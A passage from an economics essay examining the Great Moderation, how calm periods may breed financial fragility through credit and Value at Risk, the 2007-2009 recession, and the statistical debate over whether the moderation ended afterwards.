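Some economists doubted that moderate growth and low inflation were enough to prevent recessions. Zarnowitz (1999), in *Has the Business Cycle Been Abolished?*, criticised the belief that they were, however far the prices of financial assets rose. He thought it wrong to blame recessions on single shocks, and wanted economists to study credit, profits and investment again, as they once had. On that view a recession can grow out of the expansion before it, so a run of small shocks is little reason to expect that recessions will not return.

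*Whither monetary and financial stability?* (Borio and White, 2004) developed this idea into an objection to the policy explanation of the moderation. Borio and White worked at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, and first presented the paper at a Federal Reserve conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2003. When people trust a central bank to keep inflation low, firms and workers are slow to raise prices and wages in a boom. The central bank then has little reason to raise interest rates, so banks can keep lending and the prices of houses and shares keep rising. As a result, the boom lasts longer and ends worse. Japan in the late 1980s fits this description, since consumer prices there hardly rose while the prices of land and shares soared.

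If Borio and White were right, the success that Bernanke had counted on to preserve the calm could also make the next crisis larger. They proposed that central banks sometimes raise rates to restrain a credit boom even when inflation was low. This was hard to do, because higher rates would put people out of work, perhaps to stop a boom that would have ended harmlessly, and the central banker could never prove that the danger had been real.

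Two years later, the same conference discussed the legacy of Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire. Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, agreed that new financial instruments had on balance made the world much better off by spreading risk and giving more people access to credit. But Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, argued that they had also created fund managers and other intermediaries with incentives to take risks that bring good returns in most years and very bad ones in a few. He warned that economies might therefore be more exposed to turmoil from the financial sector than in the past.

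A made-up example shows why such risks are hard to see. Suppose a manager's strategy earns 2 percent more than safe bonds in 19 years out of 20 and loses 50 percent in the other. On average it loses 0.6 percent a year. Yet it has a 60 percent chance of going ten years without a loss, and in that time the manager looks skilled and collects bonuses. Investors who judge by the record will move their money to managers like this, and rivals will have to copy them or lose clients.

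Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn 2005). He defended what he called the Greenspan doctrine, a deeply held belief in what private interest and technological change could achieve in a stable economy. The doctrine depended on that stability, and Rajan had argued that the financial system might undermine it.

The trader and writer Nassim Taleb objected to the inference itself. In *The Black Swan* (2007) he described a turkey that a farmer feeds every day for a thousand days. Each meal adds to the evidence that the farmer means well, so the turkey's confidence is highest just before the farmer kills it. Taleb held that in finance a few extreme events account for most of the total gain or loss, so a record without one reveals very little about the risk. He also warned that banks were merging into a few giants, which would fail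 less often but do more damage when they did. The turkey story applies to every quiet record, so it doesn't help distinguish safe ones from dangerous ones. Borio and White, and also Rajan, gave sceptics more guidance by naming specific things to look for, such as fast credit growth or bonuses that rewarded hidden risks.

### Risk models that had only seen calm

The belief in a calmer world also entered banks' calculations, often without anyone stating it. The main tool was Value at Risk (VaR), a bank's estimate of the loss it will exceed only on a given small share of days. One simple way to calculate it is to take the fifth worst result of the past 500 days, a loss the bank exceeds on about one day in a hundred. After 500 calm days, this estimate is small. According to Gieve, many banks' models used only one year of data, and the longest records went back ten years at most.

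In *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*, Haldane (2009) measured how unusual the years from October 1998 to June 2007 were by comparing them with British records, some of which begin in the 17th century. Haldane, who was in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, called this period the "Golden Decade".

| British series | Long-run standard deviation as a multiple of that in the Golden Decade |
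|---|---|
| GDP growth | 4 |
| Unemployment | 5 |
| Inflation | 7 |
| Earnings | 12 |

The fall in share prices in October 1987 was 6.5 standard deviations when measured by the volatility of the Golden Decade. Under a normal distribution, nobody should expect to see a fall that large in the lifetime of the universe, but it had happened only eleven years before the decade began.

Regulators' stress tests reflected the recent calm. Regulators required British banks to simulate a downturn severe enough to occur only once in 25 years. In the 25 years before 2007, the largest annual fall in GDP was 1.4 percent. Over the full record, one-in-25-year downturns averaged a fall of 3.8 percent. In 2009 British GDP fell by more than 4 percent.

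Even when nothing has changed, a 25-year record is a poor guide to a one-in-25-year event, because it has a 36 percent chance of containing no such event. The starting date also mattered, because a 25-year window ending in 2006 opens in 1982, just after the slump of 1980 to 1981, so its worst year came from the milder recession of the early 1990s. The full record has the opposite problem, since it includes centuries when Britain's economy was very different. Neither figure is the true one, but a bank that prepared only for a fall of 1.4 percent was relying on the most favourable reading of the evidence.

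Haldane also calculated how the calm affected the price of put options, which insure investors by paying out if share prices drop below an agreed level. He priced them as of mid-2007, first from the returns of the Golden Decade and then from the long-run record. The Golden Decade returns made insurance against any fall below the current price about 45 percent too cheap. Insurance that paid only if prices halved was nearly 90 percent too cheap, so a seller would have charged about £10 for cover worth £100.

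The error grows with the size of the fall because small changes in the standard deviation greatly change the probability of extreme outcomes. In a normal distribution, a fall of two standard deviations or more has a probability of 1 in 44. If the seller believes the standard deviation is half as large, the same fall appears to be four standard deviations, with a probability of about 1 in 32,000. Underestimating volatility by a factor of two thus makes the seller underestimate the probability of the fall by a factor of about 700.

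Some bankers used mild stress tests without believing in them. Gieve recalled that when the Bank of England warned the heads of large banks in 2006 and 2007, they mostly agreed that a correction was coming, but trusted their risk systems to see them through. Haldane described a seminar a few years before the crisis, at which officials asked bankers why their stress tests were so modest. One banker answered that nobody had any incentive to run a severe test, because in a severe shock they would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway. If that was typical, longer records would not have helped much, because bankers would have found other ways to keep the tests mild.

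### What 24 quiet years could prove

The United States had no general banking crisis from 1984 to 2007. How strongly this supports claim 4 depends on how likely it would have been if the risk of a crisis had not changed. The financial economist Jon Danielsson and his co-authors report that a rich country has a banking crisis about once in 37 years. If crises arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of having none in T years is exp(−T/37). For 24 years that is exp(−0.65), or 52 percent, so the absence of a crisis was slightly more likely than not even with an unchanged risk.

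| True frequency of banking crises | Chance of 24 years without one |
|---|---|
| Once in 20 years | 30% |
| Once in 37 years | 52% |
| Once in 74 years | 72% |
| Never | 100% |

The absence of a crisis from 1984 to 2007 was less than twice as likely if crises had ended for good as if they still came at the old rate of one every 37 years on average. An economist who in 1984 saw a 10 percent chance that crises had ended, and otherwise expected the old rate to continue, should have raised that chance to about 18 percent by 2007. Rejecting the old rate at the usual one-in-twenty threshold would have taken about 111 years without a crisis.

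The same reasoning applies to recessions. Gordon counted eight between the Second World War and 1982 and singled out two as severe. If one recession in four is severe, the chance that both recessions after 1984 would be mild is 56 percent.

These are rough figures. The formula assumes the risk is the same every year, but Borio and White thought it rose during credit booms. If they were right, a quiet stretch at the top of a boom would be even less reassuring. The rate of once in 37 years is an average over countries with different banking systems, and it depends on what counts as a crisis. Other rich countries, including Sweden, Finland and Japan, had banking crises in the 1990s.

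Some datasets also count the failure of hundreds of American savings and loan associations (lenders that specialised in mortgages) in the 1980s and early 1990s as a banking crisis. By that count, the United States had one crisis in 24 years, about as many as the old rate predicts, so its record was not unusually quiet.

The strongest case for a lower crisis rate starts in 1934, when federal deposit insurance began, and is closer to what Burns and Lucas had in mind. If one leaves out the savings and loan failures, the country then went 74 years without a crisis, which had only about a 14 percent chance of happening at the old rate. That would be fair evidence that the reforms of the 1930s had helped, though it has little to do with anything that changed in 1984. If one counts the savings and loan failures, the chance of at most one crisis in those 74 years at the old rate is 41 percent.

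## 2007 to 2009: the crisis, and the argument that calm had bred it

The calm ended in December 2007, when the United States entered a recession that lasted until June 2009. Rich, in *The Great Recession*, puts the fall in real GDP at 4.3 percent from peak to trough. Statisticians have since revised the figures, and the growth rates in *Real Gross Domestic Product*, a table in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, now imply a fall of about 3.8 percent. Unemployment rose from 5.0 percent in December 2007 to a high of 10.0 percent in October 2009, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Recession of 2007–2009* (2012). The FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, counted 489 bank failures from 2008 to 2013. House prices fell by about 30 percent from their 2006 peak, and the net worth of American households fell from about $69 trillion to $55 trillion.

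### How improbable the recession looked

The worst quarter was the last one of 2008, when GDP shrank at an annual rate of 8.5 percent, or about 2.2 percent in the quarter. Growth had averaged about 0.8 percent a quarter since spring 1984, so this was 3.0 points below average. How surprising that was depends on which period's standard deviation is used. Gadea-Rivas and colleagues put the standard deviation of quarterly growth at 0.50 for spring 1984 to the end of 2007, and at 1.12 for the years before.

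| Years that supply the standard deviation | Standard deviation of quarterly growth | Distance below average in late 2008 | Frequency under a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 to 2007 | 0.50 | 6.0 standard deviations | One quarter in a billion |
| Before 1984 | 1.12 | 2.7 standard deviations | One quarter in about 270 |

A billion quarters is 250 million years, while 270 quarters is a little under 70 years.

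This somewhat overstates the surprise, because growth carries over from one quarter to the next and GDP had already shrunk by about 0.5 percent in the third quarter of 2008. Given that fall, Blanchard and Simon's equation for 1982 to 2000 would have forecast growth of 0.2 percent for the fourth quarter. Actual growth was 2.4 points lower. That error is 4.3 times the typical shock in the equation, and one that large should happen about once in 25,000 years. With their equation for 1947 to 1981, the error is 2.35 times the typical shock, which should happen about once in 27 years.

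GDP had fallen about as fast before as it did in the worst quarter of the crisis. It shrank at an annual rate of 10.0 percent in early 1958 and 8.0 percent in spring 1980. Between spring 1984 and the end of 2007, the steepest fall was 3.6 percent, in late 1990.

The normal distribution also makes extreme quarters look rarer than they are. Kurtosis, one measure of how often a series produces extreme values, is 3 for a normal distribution, but Gadea-Rivas and colleagues report 5.94 for American growth. Cúrdia, Del Negro and Greenwald (2013) fitted a large model of the American economy to data from 1964 to 2011. They found strong evidence that shocks followed a Student's t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with fatter tails than the normal, even when they excluded the Great Recession. Suppose growth followed such a curve with four degrees of freedom (the number that sets how fat the tails are)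 and the calm period's standard deviation of 0.50. A quarter six standard deviations below average would then come about once in 1,900 quarters instead of once in a billion. That is still rare, but an official or a banker might plausibly prepare for it.

Bankers had the same problem with daily prices. In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Haldane pointed out that a normal distribution makes even one such day all but impossible, and said the simpler explanation was that the model was wrong.

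Ng and Tambalotti (2012), in *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*, took a full model of the economy, of the type that central banks use, and forecast growth, inflation and the federal funds rate for 2008 and 2009 in two ways. The first forecast assumed that the moderation was permanent and estimated the whole model on data from late 1984 to the end of 2007. The second kept the same estimates of how the economy responds to shocks, but measured the size of the shocks on data going back to 1954. They concluded that the recession was "entirely off the radar" in the first forecast, and unlikely but far from impossible in the second.

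Using the longer data barely changed the central forecasts, which still did not predict a recession, but it widened the range of possible outcomes enough to include one. The exercise is close to the shock swap that Stock and Watson had used before the crisis, and any economist who took the good-luck hypothesis seriously could have run it in 2007. If the calm came from small shocks that might grow again, it was prudent to plan for shocks like the old ones.

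Ng and Tambalotti showed that forecasters who relied on the calm years would underestimate the chance of a deep recession. MacroBusiness' *The Great Modulation* (2012), an Australian market commentary, took this as proof that the economist Hyman Minsky was right that calm breeds crisis, but the result would hold even if the calm had done nothing to cause a recession.

### Bad policy, misjudged risk or a larger shock

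Taylor blamed the Federal Reserve. As Gadea-Rivas and colleagues summarise his argument, the Fed departed from the standard rules of monetary policy between 2003 and 2010, which he called the "Great Deviation", and so worsened the imbalances that led to the recession. The Fed lowered the federal funds rate to 1 percent in mid-2003 and kept it there for a year. Inflation was then roughly 2 percent and output roughly 2 percent below trend, for which Taylor's formula gives a rate of about 3 percent. On this view, cheap borrowing fuelled the housing boom, and the moderation ended because the Fed had stopped following the policy that produced it.

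That would confirm the policy explanation of the calm but refute the forecast that it would last, since Bernanke had expected policymakers to remember what they had learned. Bernanke, by then chairman of the Fed, replied in 2010 that Taylor's formula gives rates much closer to the actual ones when it uses the inflation forecasts officials had at the time. Taylor and Orphanides had already had much the same disagreement about the 1970s. Britain also had a housing boom, although the Bank of England never cut its rate below 3.5 percent in those years, so low interest rates were probably not the whole cause.

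An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, blames the opposite mistake, monetary policy that was too tight. Total spending in dollars had grown by about 5.4 percent a year for 17 years before its growth rate fell to minus 3 percent in 2008 and 2009. The essay argues that such a collapse is almost always a failure of monetary policy, and that this one made the financial crisis much worse. The Fed did cut its rate from 5.25 percent in September 2007 to nearly zero in December 2008, but the rate that the economy needed may have fallen faster. Both criticisms could be right, because policy could have been too loose in 2004 and too tight in 2008.

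Charles Bean, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in 2010 that people had misperceived risk. Haldane explained this misperception as disaster myopia. People judge an event less likely the longer ago it last happened, and once the probability seems low enough they treat it as zero. He also showed how quickly estimates of risk can change. When he added the first year and a half of the crisis to share-price data ending in July 2007, his estimates of British banks' Value at Risk rose by almost 60 percent on average and more than doubled for some banks. Potter (2011), in *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*, accepted that critics were right to fault economists for failing to foresee either the fall in house prices or the way it spread through the financial system.

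Stock and Watson (2012) found the recession less novel. Their model summarised many economic series with a few common factors, and the factors that accounted for the recession had also driven earlier recessions. These factors moved much further than usual, but the economy responded to them about as it always had. The failure of Lehman Brothers was new, but its effect on output and employment differed from that of past disturbances mainly in size. This fits the good-luck hypothesis well, since the main change was the return of large shocks.

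But the shocks in such a model are again forecast errors. If lenders had become so fragile that a modest loss on mortgages caused several to fail, the result would appear in the model as a very large shock. Stock's finding that the shock was large and the response ordinary therefore does not show where the shock came from.

Taylor and Stock read the calm and the crisis as having separate causes. In Bean's reading, the calm led people to underestimate risk. Minsky went further, arguing that a long calm also changes the financial system itself, so that risk rises as people increasingly underestimate it. Claim 4 was unproven in 2007, and if Minsky was right, the calm years that seemed to support it had made it less likely to be true.

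### How stability can produce fragility

Minsky set out his financial instability hypothesis in 1977, and economists usually sum it up in his phrase "stability is destabilizing". Suppose a landlord collects $10 million a year in rent. Just after a slump, banks are cautious and lend him $80 million at 5 percent. He pays $4 million a year in interest and can easily repay some of the loan each year. After some years with few defaults, banks will lend $180 million against the same building. The interest is now $9 million, which the rent covers, but he has to renew the loan when it falls due. A few quiet years later, banks will lend $250 million. The interest of $12.5 million exceeds the rent, so he can pay it only by borrowing more as the building's price rises. He will be ruined if the price stops rising, even if it never falls. Minsky called these three stages hedge, speculative and Ponzi finance.

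This story depends on bankers growing careless. Value at Risk can produce the same result among careful bankers who follow their own rules exactly.

Suppose a bank has $100 million of its own capital and will not let its one-day-in-a-hundred VaR exceed $23 million. Under a normal distribution, that VaR is about 2.3 times the daily standard deviation of its holdings. When the holdings have a daily volatility of 1 percent, the bank may own $1 billion of them, because 2.3 percent of $1 billion is $23 million. The rest of the money it borrows. What follows has four steps:

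1. Markets become calm and measured volatility halves to 0.5 percent. The same limit now allows the bank to own $2 billion, so it borrows another $1 billion and buys more.
2. Prices fall by 3 percent in a day. The bank loses $60 million, more than half its capital. Had it stayed at $1 billion, it would have lost $30 million.
3. Measured volatility jumps to 1.5 percent, and the limit now allows holdings of only about $670 million. The bank still has $1.94 billion, so it must sell about $1.27 billion. Without the calm spell, it would have had to sell about $300 million.
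4. Other banks with similar rules are selling too. Prices fall further, which raises measured volatility and lowers every bank's limit again.

| Stage | Daily volatility | Holdings the limit allows | VaR at the limit | Loss if prices then fall 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 1% | $1 billion | $23 million | $30 million |
| Long calm | 0.5% | $2 billion | $23 million | $60 million |
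| After the shock | 1.5% | $670 million | $23 million | $20 million |

The bank's reported VaR stays at $23 million throughout the calm, so a supervisor who looks only at that number does not see that the possible loss in a crash has doubled. If a crash is no less likely than before, tail risk has risen even though every daily figure is correct.

A VaR limit allows a bank to borrow more but doesn't force it to. The pressure to borrow came from elsewhere. Haldane reports that the Bank of England saw firms competing hard to match one another's returns. Banks' balance sheets more than tripled between October 1998 and June 2007. The economists Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin found that the leverage of financial firms (their assets per dollar of capital) can rise in booms, and attributed this to how firms manage risk. The example also assumes that the estimate of volatility responds quickly.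 A bank that bases its estimate on a long record expands more slowly in a calm and sells more slowly after a shock.

Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov named the idea the volatility paradox in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* (2014). In their model, some people manage productive assets better than everyone else and buy them partly with borrowed money. After losses, they have to sell to people who use the assets less productively and so pay less for them, and the falling price causes further losses. The economy's total risk therefore comes from both outside disturbances and the turmoil that forced selling adds. When the outside disturbances become smaller, the skilled managers borrow more and keep less capital to absorb losses, so the turmoil from forced selling remains even when those disturbances are very small.

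The original result is mainly that crises persist even when the outside world becomes calmer, though economists often cite the paradox for the stronger claim that lower volatility makes a crisis more likely. Brunnermeier and Sannikov do find that instruments for sharing risk, such as mortgage-backed securities, can lead to more borrowing and more frequent crises.

### Two centuries of stock prices

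Evidence for the Minsky view has to come from many crises, because one crisis after one calm could be a coincidence. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, collected monthly share prices for 60 countries, going back to 1800 for the United States and Britain. They measured each year's volatility as the standard deviation of its twelve monthly inflation-adjusted returns. They took their crisis dates from Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which gave them 259 banking crises in about 3,700 country-years.

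The normal level of volatility differs between countries, and in Turkey it averaged more than 50 percent a year. Danielsson and colleagues therefore estimated a slow-moving trend for each country, using only the data available up to each year, and measured how far volatility stood above or below it. They then estimated how the average of these deviations over the previous five years was related to the chance that a crisis would begin.

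Once they allowed for inflation, government debt, income and political institutions, volatility below its trend predicted crises but the level of volatility did not. For each 1 percent that volatility stayed below trend over five years, the probability of a crisis rose by 1.01 percent. Both the 1 and the 1.01 seem to be percentage points, which would make the effect large, since a typical rich country has had a crisis in about 2.7 percent of years. The effect was smaller when they averaged over one year (0.64) or ten (0.84). They suggest that people need a few years to change their expectations, and that low volatility eventually seems normal and no longer encourages extra risk.

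However, when Danielsson and colleagues grouped the crises into 48 episodes, volatility averaged only about half a point below trend over the preceding five years. If the units are as they seem, that would add about half a percentage point to the 2.7 percent yearly risk of a crisis.

They also measured how well low volatility distinguishes years in which a crisis began from other years, using a score called the AUROC. This is the probability that an indicator gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen crisis year than to a randomly chosen ordinary year. Low volatility scored 76 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 100 percent for a perfect indicator.

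Crises are so rare that most alarms from an indicator with this score would be false. It might flag 69 percent of crisis years and 31 percent of the others. In 1,000 country-years with 27 crises, it would correctly flag about 19 crises, but also about 300 years without one. A flagged year would then have about a 6 percent chance of a crisis, compared with about 1 percent for an unflagged year. That difference is useful to a supervisor deciding how much capital banks should hold, but a 6 percent chance is too low to predict that a crisis is coming.

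Danielsson and colleagues also looked for the links between calm and crisis. Using credit data for 37 countries since the 1960s and bank data for 31 countries since the 1980s, they found that a point of low volatility was associated with 0.73 points more credit relative to its trend and 0.63 points more leverage. Leverage rose after calm periods even when they held the amount of credit constant, as the VaR mechanism predicts.

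The most serious difficulty in applying the study to the Great Moderation is that it measures the volatility of share prices, not of GDP. In its sample, average share price volatility was higher in 1985 to 2006 than in any earlier period compared, while output in most rich countries was unusually steady. The result is therefore little direct evidence on whether steady growth breeds crises. It also fits poorly with the idea that the whole moderation bred the crisis, because the estimated effect peaks after about five years and the moderation had lasted 23. It fits better with the idea that calm markets in the years just before 2007 encouraged banks to borrow.

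The link is also absent from some parts of the data. From 1800 to 1913, neither low nor high volatility had a significant relation to banking crises. Danielsson and colleagues reasonably reply that few people owned shares then and that most banks were partnerships, whose owners bore the losses themselves. They also found no significant relation for 24 rich countries from 1967 to 2006, whether they used the original list of crises or a different one by Christina and David Romer. They attribute this to the small number of crises, and they did find a significant effect when they limited their own sample to 1985 to 2006 or left out the largest international crises. Still, a relation that shows up only with many countries or many decades is weak support for an account of one country in one decade.

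Credit may account for most of the power to predict crises. In 2012 Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor (not the John Taylor of the Taylor rule) used the growth of bank lending to predict crises and reached an AUROC of 72 percent. On their sample, Danielsson and colleagues reached 80 percent with low volatility alone and 85 percent with volatility and lending together. Volatility therefore seems to contain some information that lending does not, though the two models differ in other ways.

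A later study suggested that credit and asset prices were much stronger signals. *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), by Robin Greenwood, Samuel Hanson, Andrei Shleifer and Jakob Sørensen, found that after three years of fast growth in both, a country had about a 40 percent chance of a financial crisis within the next three years, compared with about 7 percent in normal times. This is compatible with Minsky's view that calm leads to crises through lending, but it suggests that calm without a lending boom is much less worrying, and that supervisors should spend more time on loans than on volatility.

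In a companion note, *Low risk as a predictor of financial crises*, Danielsson and colleagues write that the causal chain from low volatility to lending to crisis holds in the data. Their regressions show that these things tend to happen in that order, but something else, such as a wave of deregulation, could both calm markets and encourage lending. They controlled for interest rates, which removes one such possible cause.

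### Debt, steadier growth and deeper slumps

In *Macrofinancial History and the New Business Cycle Facts* (2017), Òscar Jordà, Schularick and Taylor compared advanced economies over more than a century. They studied output instead of share prices, which brought them closer to the question the moderation had raised. Credit was a fairly stable share of GDP for about a hundred years, then rose steeply in the last four decades. Economies with more credit had somewhat less volatile output, but they also grew more slowly and had a greater risk of rare, severe downturns. This combination of smaller fluctuations and worse disasters makes claim 1 true and claim 4 false.

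In *Leverage and Deepening Business-Cycle Skewness* (2020), Henrik Jensen, Ivan Petrella, Søren Hove Ravn and Emiliano Santoro explained how debt could make booms smoother and recessions deeper. People who borrow against a house can borrow only up to some share of its value. When credit is tight, most of them want to borrow more than they can, so their spending rises and falls with the price of the house. When credit is easy, they already have about as much debt as they want, so a higher price makes little difference to them, but a lower one forces them to cut back.

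Suppose a family has a house worth $100,000 and would like a debt of $80,000.

| House price | Spending when lenders allow 50% of the value | Spending when lenders allow 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Rises 10% | $5,000 higher | No change |
| Falls 10% | $5,000 lower | $8,000 lower |

If the price is equally likely to rise or fall, the standard deviation of the family's spending is $5,000 under tight credit and $4,000 under easy credit. Easy credit makes spending steadier by the usual measure, but spending falls 60 percent more in a bad year. An economist who observed only good years under easy credit would see no change in spending.

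American growth has the lopsided shape that this mechanism would produce. The usual measure is skewness, which is zero when large deviations above and below the average balance out, and negative when they are mostly below it. The skewness of FRED's quarterly growth rates is as follows:

| Period | Skewness of growth | Best quarter, annual rate | Worst quarter, annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1947 to end of 1983 | 0.0 | 16.7% | −10.0% |
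| Spring 1984 to end of 2007 | −0.4 | 7.5% | −3.6% |
| Spring 1984 to mid-2009 | −1.2 | 7.5% | −8.5% |

After 1984 the economy had no booms as large as those of the earlier period, but it did have a slump nearly as large as the earlier ones. Most of the negative skewness in growth comes from the six quarters of that slump, the Great Recession. An economist could have calculated a skewness of −0.4 at the end of 2007, but that was not clearly different from zero, because chance alone often produces a skewness of a quarter of a point either way in a sample as short as 1984 to 2007.

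Forecasters probably cannot do much better even now. In *When Is Growth at Risk?* (2020), Mikkel Plagborg-Møller, Lucrezia Reichlin, Giovanni Ricco and Thomas Hasenzagl tested a wide range of economic and financial indicators for 13 advanced economies. None gave robust and precise advance warning of tail risks to growth, and they found that economists can estimate little from the data about the distribution of future growth except its average. Greenwood and colleagues had more success because they tried to predict whether a crisis would start within three years, which is easier than predicting how far output will fall in a given quarter. An economist in 2007 could have learned more about the danger from how fast lending and house prices had risen than from past economic growth.

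## 2009 to 2026: did the moderation end?

The tests that first revealed the Great Moderation still detected it after the Great Recession. In a study whose final version appeared in 2018, Gadea-Rivas and colleagues reran McConnell and Perez Quiros's search for a break, using data through the end of 2013. The test again placed the break in 1984, but in the second quarter instead of the first. Its largest statistic was 15.70, compared with 17.80 in the original study. Chance alone would produce a statistic of at least 15.70 about three times in a thousand.

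The rerun was almost bound to produce the result it did, because the search can identify only one break, and volatility fell so much in 1984 that a smaller rise in 2008 would not have displaced that break. The search also excludes the last 15 percent of the sample, which here is everything after 2004.

Gadea-Rivas and colleagues therefore added tests that allow several breaks. One of them keeps a running total of the squared deviations of growth from its average. If volatility is constant, the total climbs steadily and reaches about 60 percent of its final value after 60 percent of the quarters. If the squared deviations instead average 4 in the first 60 quarters of a sample and 1 in the last 40, the total after 60 quarters is 240 out of a final 280, or 86 percent. The gap of 26 percentage points marks the break. With these tests, they found one break, in 1984 or the last quarter of 1983,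 and none around 2008.

### Moving and lengthening the recession

The recession was still at the end of the data, where tests for a break are weakest. Gadea-Rivas and colleagues altered the data and ran the tests again to check whether the first round had missed a break. They worked with the 24 quarters from early 2008 to the end of 2013, which included six quarters of recession and eighteen of slow recovery.

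They first inserted these quarters at each point of the calm period. In about 93 percent of the positions, the tests found the 1984 break and no other. In the remaining cases, the recession fell within the first ten quarters of the calm, and the only difference was that the tests dated the break later. Scattering the quarters through the calm period in random blocks gave much the same result.

They then extended the data beyond 2013 by 5, 10 or 15 years, drawing the new quarters at random from different parts of the record. The table shows how often one of the tests found only the 1984 break.

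| What the added years resemble | 5 years added | 10 years added | 15 years added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 2013 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2008 to 2013, with swings enlarged to their size before 1984 | 97% | 92% | 78% |
| The years before 1984 | 68% | 24% | 6% |

Only a return to the pre-1984 economy would have overturned the finding of a moderation, and detecting that return would have taken six years with one test and eight with the other. Detecting the calm had taken about as long, since the 1984 break became clear only around 1991. If the American economy had gone back to its old behaviour at the start of 2014, economists using these tests would have learned of it between 2020 and 2022.

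The bottom row also shows a weakness in the tests. After 15 added years, the most common result was no break at all, in 41 percent of simulations by one test and 69 percent by the other. Yet every simulated series still contained the actual calm of 1984 to 2007, when volatility was less than half its earlier level. The tests detect lasting changes well but can miss a temporary calm, and they could probably also miss a temporary rise in volatility. Because they found no break in 2008, there is good evidence against a full return to the volatility of the 1970s, but much weaker evidence against anything smaller.

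### Calm expansions and deep recessions

In the middle row, the added years were as volatile as the years before 1984, yet the tests still mostly indicated that the moderation was intact. Gadea-Rivas and colleagues explain that the volatility in those simulations came from a few very bad quarters, while in the older data it was spread over many. Their tests give extreme quarters limited weight, so as not to mistake a fat-tailed series for one with a break. In one simulated future, a deep recession occurred about every five years, and the tests still indicated that the moderation continued. That result therefore means only that most quarters are calm.

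They concluded that the moderation was a feature of expansions and was unrelated to how deep or frequent recessions were. They found no significant difference between the Great Recession and the recessions before 1984 (p = 0.61), but with only six quarters of data, their test could detect only a large difference. The result therefore doesn't prove that recessions had stayed the same, though it gives no support to the belief that they had become milder.

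Recoveries had changed much more clearly. In the first year after a recession, growth averaged 1.63 percent a quarter before 1984, 0.61 percent between 1984 and 2007, and 0.66 percent after the Great Recession. Over a full year, that is growth of 6.7 percent before 1984 and 2.7 percent after the Great Recession. Very fast growth raises the standard deviation just as a slump does, so part of the measured calm came from having fewer very strong quarters.

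To test how much weak recoveries mattered, Gadea-Rivas and colleagues took the simulations that added 15 years like 2008 to 2013 and replaced the first year of each recovery with one from before 1984. The share in which the moderation held fell from 100 percent to about half. When they also enlarged the swings, it fell below 10 percent. In their VoxEU column, they suggested that low volatility may result in weak expansions. The simulations show that the two occur together in the data, but weak recoveries could have other causes, such as slower labour force growth.

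Economists who agreed that the calm had survived still disagreed about its cause. Gadea-Rivas and colleagues argued that it had outlasted both terrible luck and a departure from good monetary policy, so its source must lie in the structure of the private economy. Perron and Yamamoto (2020), in *The Great Moderation: Updated Evidence*, also found no break after 2008, but they saw support for the good-luck hypothesis, because the size of the shocks had changed in the 1980s and the way they spread through the economy had not.

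### Why other economists found that it had ended

In *Is the Great Moderation Over?* (2009), Clark, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, fitted an autoregression to data from 1960 to mid-2009, letting the coefficients and the size of the shocks change over time. He then calculated what the standard deviation of growth would be if each quarter's conditions lasted forever. At annual rates, it fell from 5.4 percentage points in 1980 to 2.1 in 1986. By mid-2009 it had risen to 3.5, about its 1983 level, so the recession had undone roughly two fifths of the moderation.

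The rise in volatility was narrower than the fall had been. It was large for goods, investment and overall inflation, but small for services, inventories and inflation without food and energy. Clark also estimated a model with six variables, in which larger shocks to financial markets explained 37 percent of the rise in the variance of output outside housebuilding, larger shocks to oil prices 33 percent, and shocks to housebuilding under 4 percent. Because he had fixed the model's coefficients in advance, it could attribute the rise only to shocks, so its results are not independent evidence that the recession was bad luck. He predicted that volatility would usually be low, with occasional shifts to a high level, and this prediction held for the next decade.

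Several others were less hopeful. According to Gadea-Rivas and colleagues, John Keating and Victor Valcarcel studied output and inflation in eight countries over 140 years and found in 2012 that the crisis had wiped out the gains in stability in almost all of them. In 2013 Serena Ng and Jonathan Wright argued that the financial origin of recent recessions had ended the earlier stability. Even Stock and Watson, who had done much to document the calm, wrote in 2017 that it had lasted until 2007, after which the economy seemed to have returned to a more volatile regime.

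These economists disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. The standard deviation of quarterly growth was 0.50 from 1984 to 2007 and 0.80 from 2008 to 2013, so the variance rose to about 2.6 times its earlier level. An economist who chooses 2008 as the break date in advance and assumes normally distributed growth can call that rise highly significant. But those six years began with a recession, and any period chosen to start with one will look volatile. The break tests instead check for a lasting change in the volatility of ordinary quarters.

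Charles, Darné and Ferrara (2018), in *Does the Great Recession Imply the End of the Great Moderation?*, studied ten rich countries, including Japan, Germany and Australia. They used tests that separate lasting breaks from temporary ones, and found that the recession had a dramatic but brief effect on growth and none on its volatility. This result depends largely on how the tests classify the recession, because if economists treat a slump as a temporary fall in average growth, its worst quarters no longer count as evidence of high volatility. According to a summary of the study by SKEMA, a French business school, volatility had remained low since 2011, though the pandemic might cause a lasting change.

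The starting date also matters. McConnell and Perez Quiros, who started in 1953, had found no period of calm before the 1970s. Perron and Yamamoto started in 1960, to keep the Korean War from affecting the result, and found two breaks in the volatility of output up to 2018, a rise in 1970 and a fall in 1983. They estimated that volatility tripled in 1970. This is hard to reconcile with Stock and Watson's figures by decade, which rise by only about a third from the 1960s to the 1970s, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. If Perron and Yamamoto are right, the turbulence of the 1970s was the exception, and the moderation was partly a return to normal.

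### The pandemic as an outlier or a new regime

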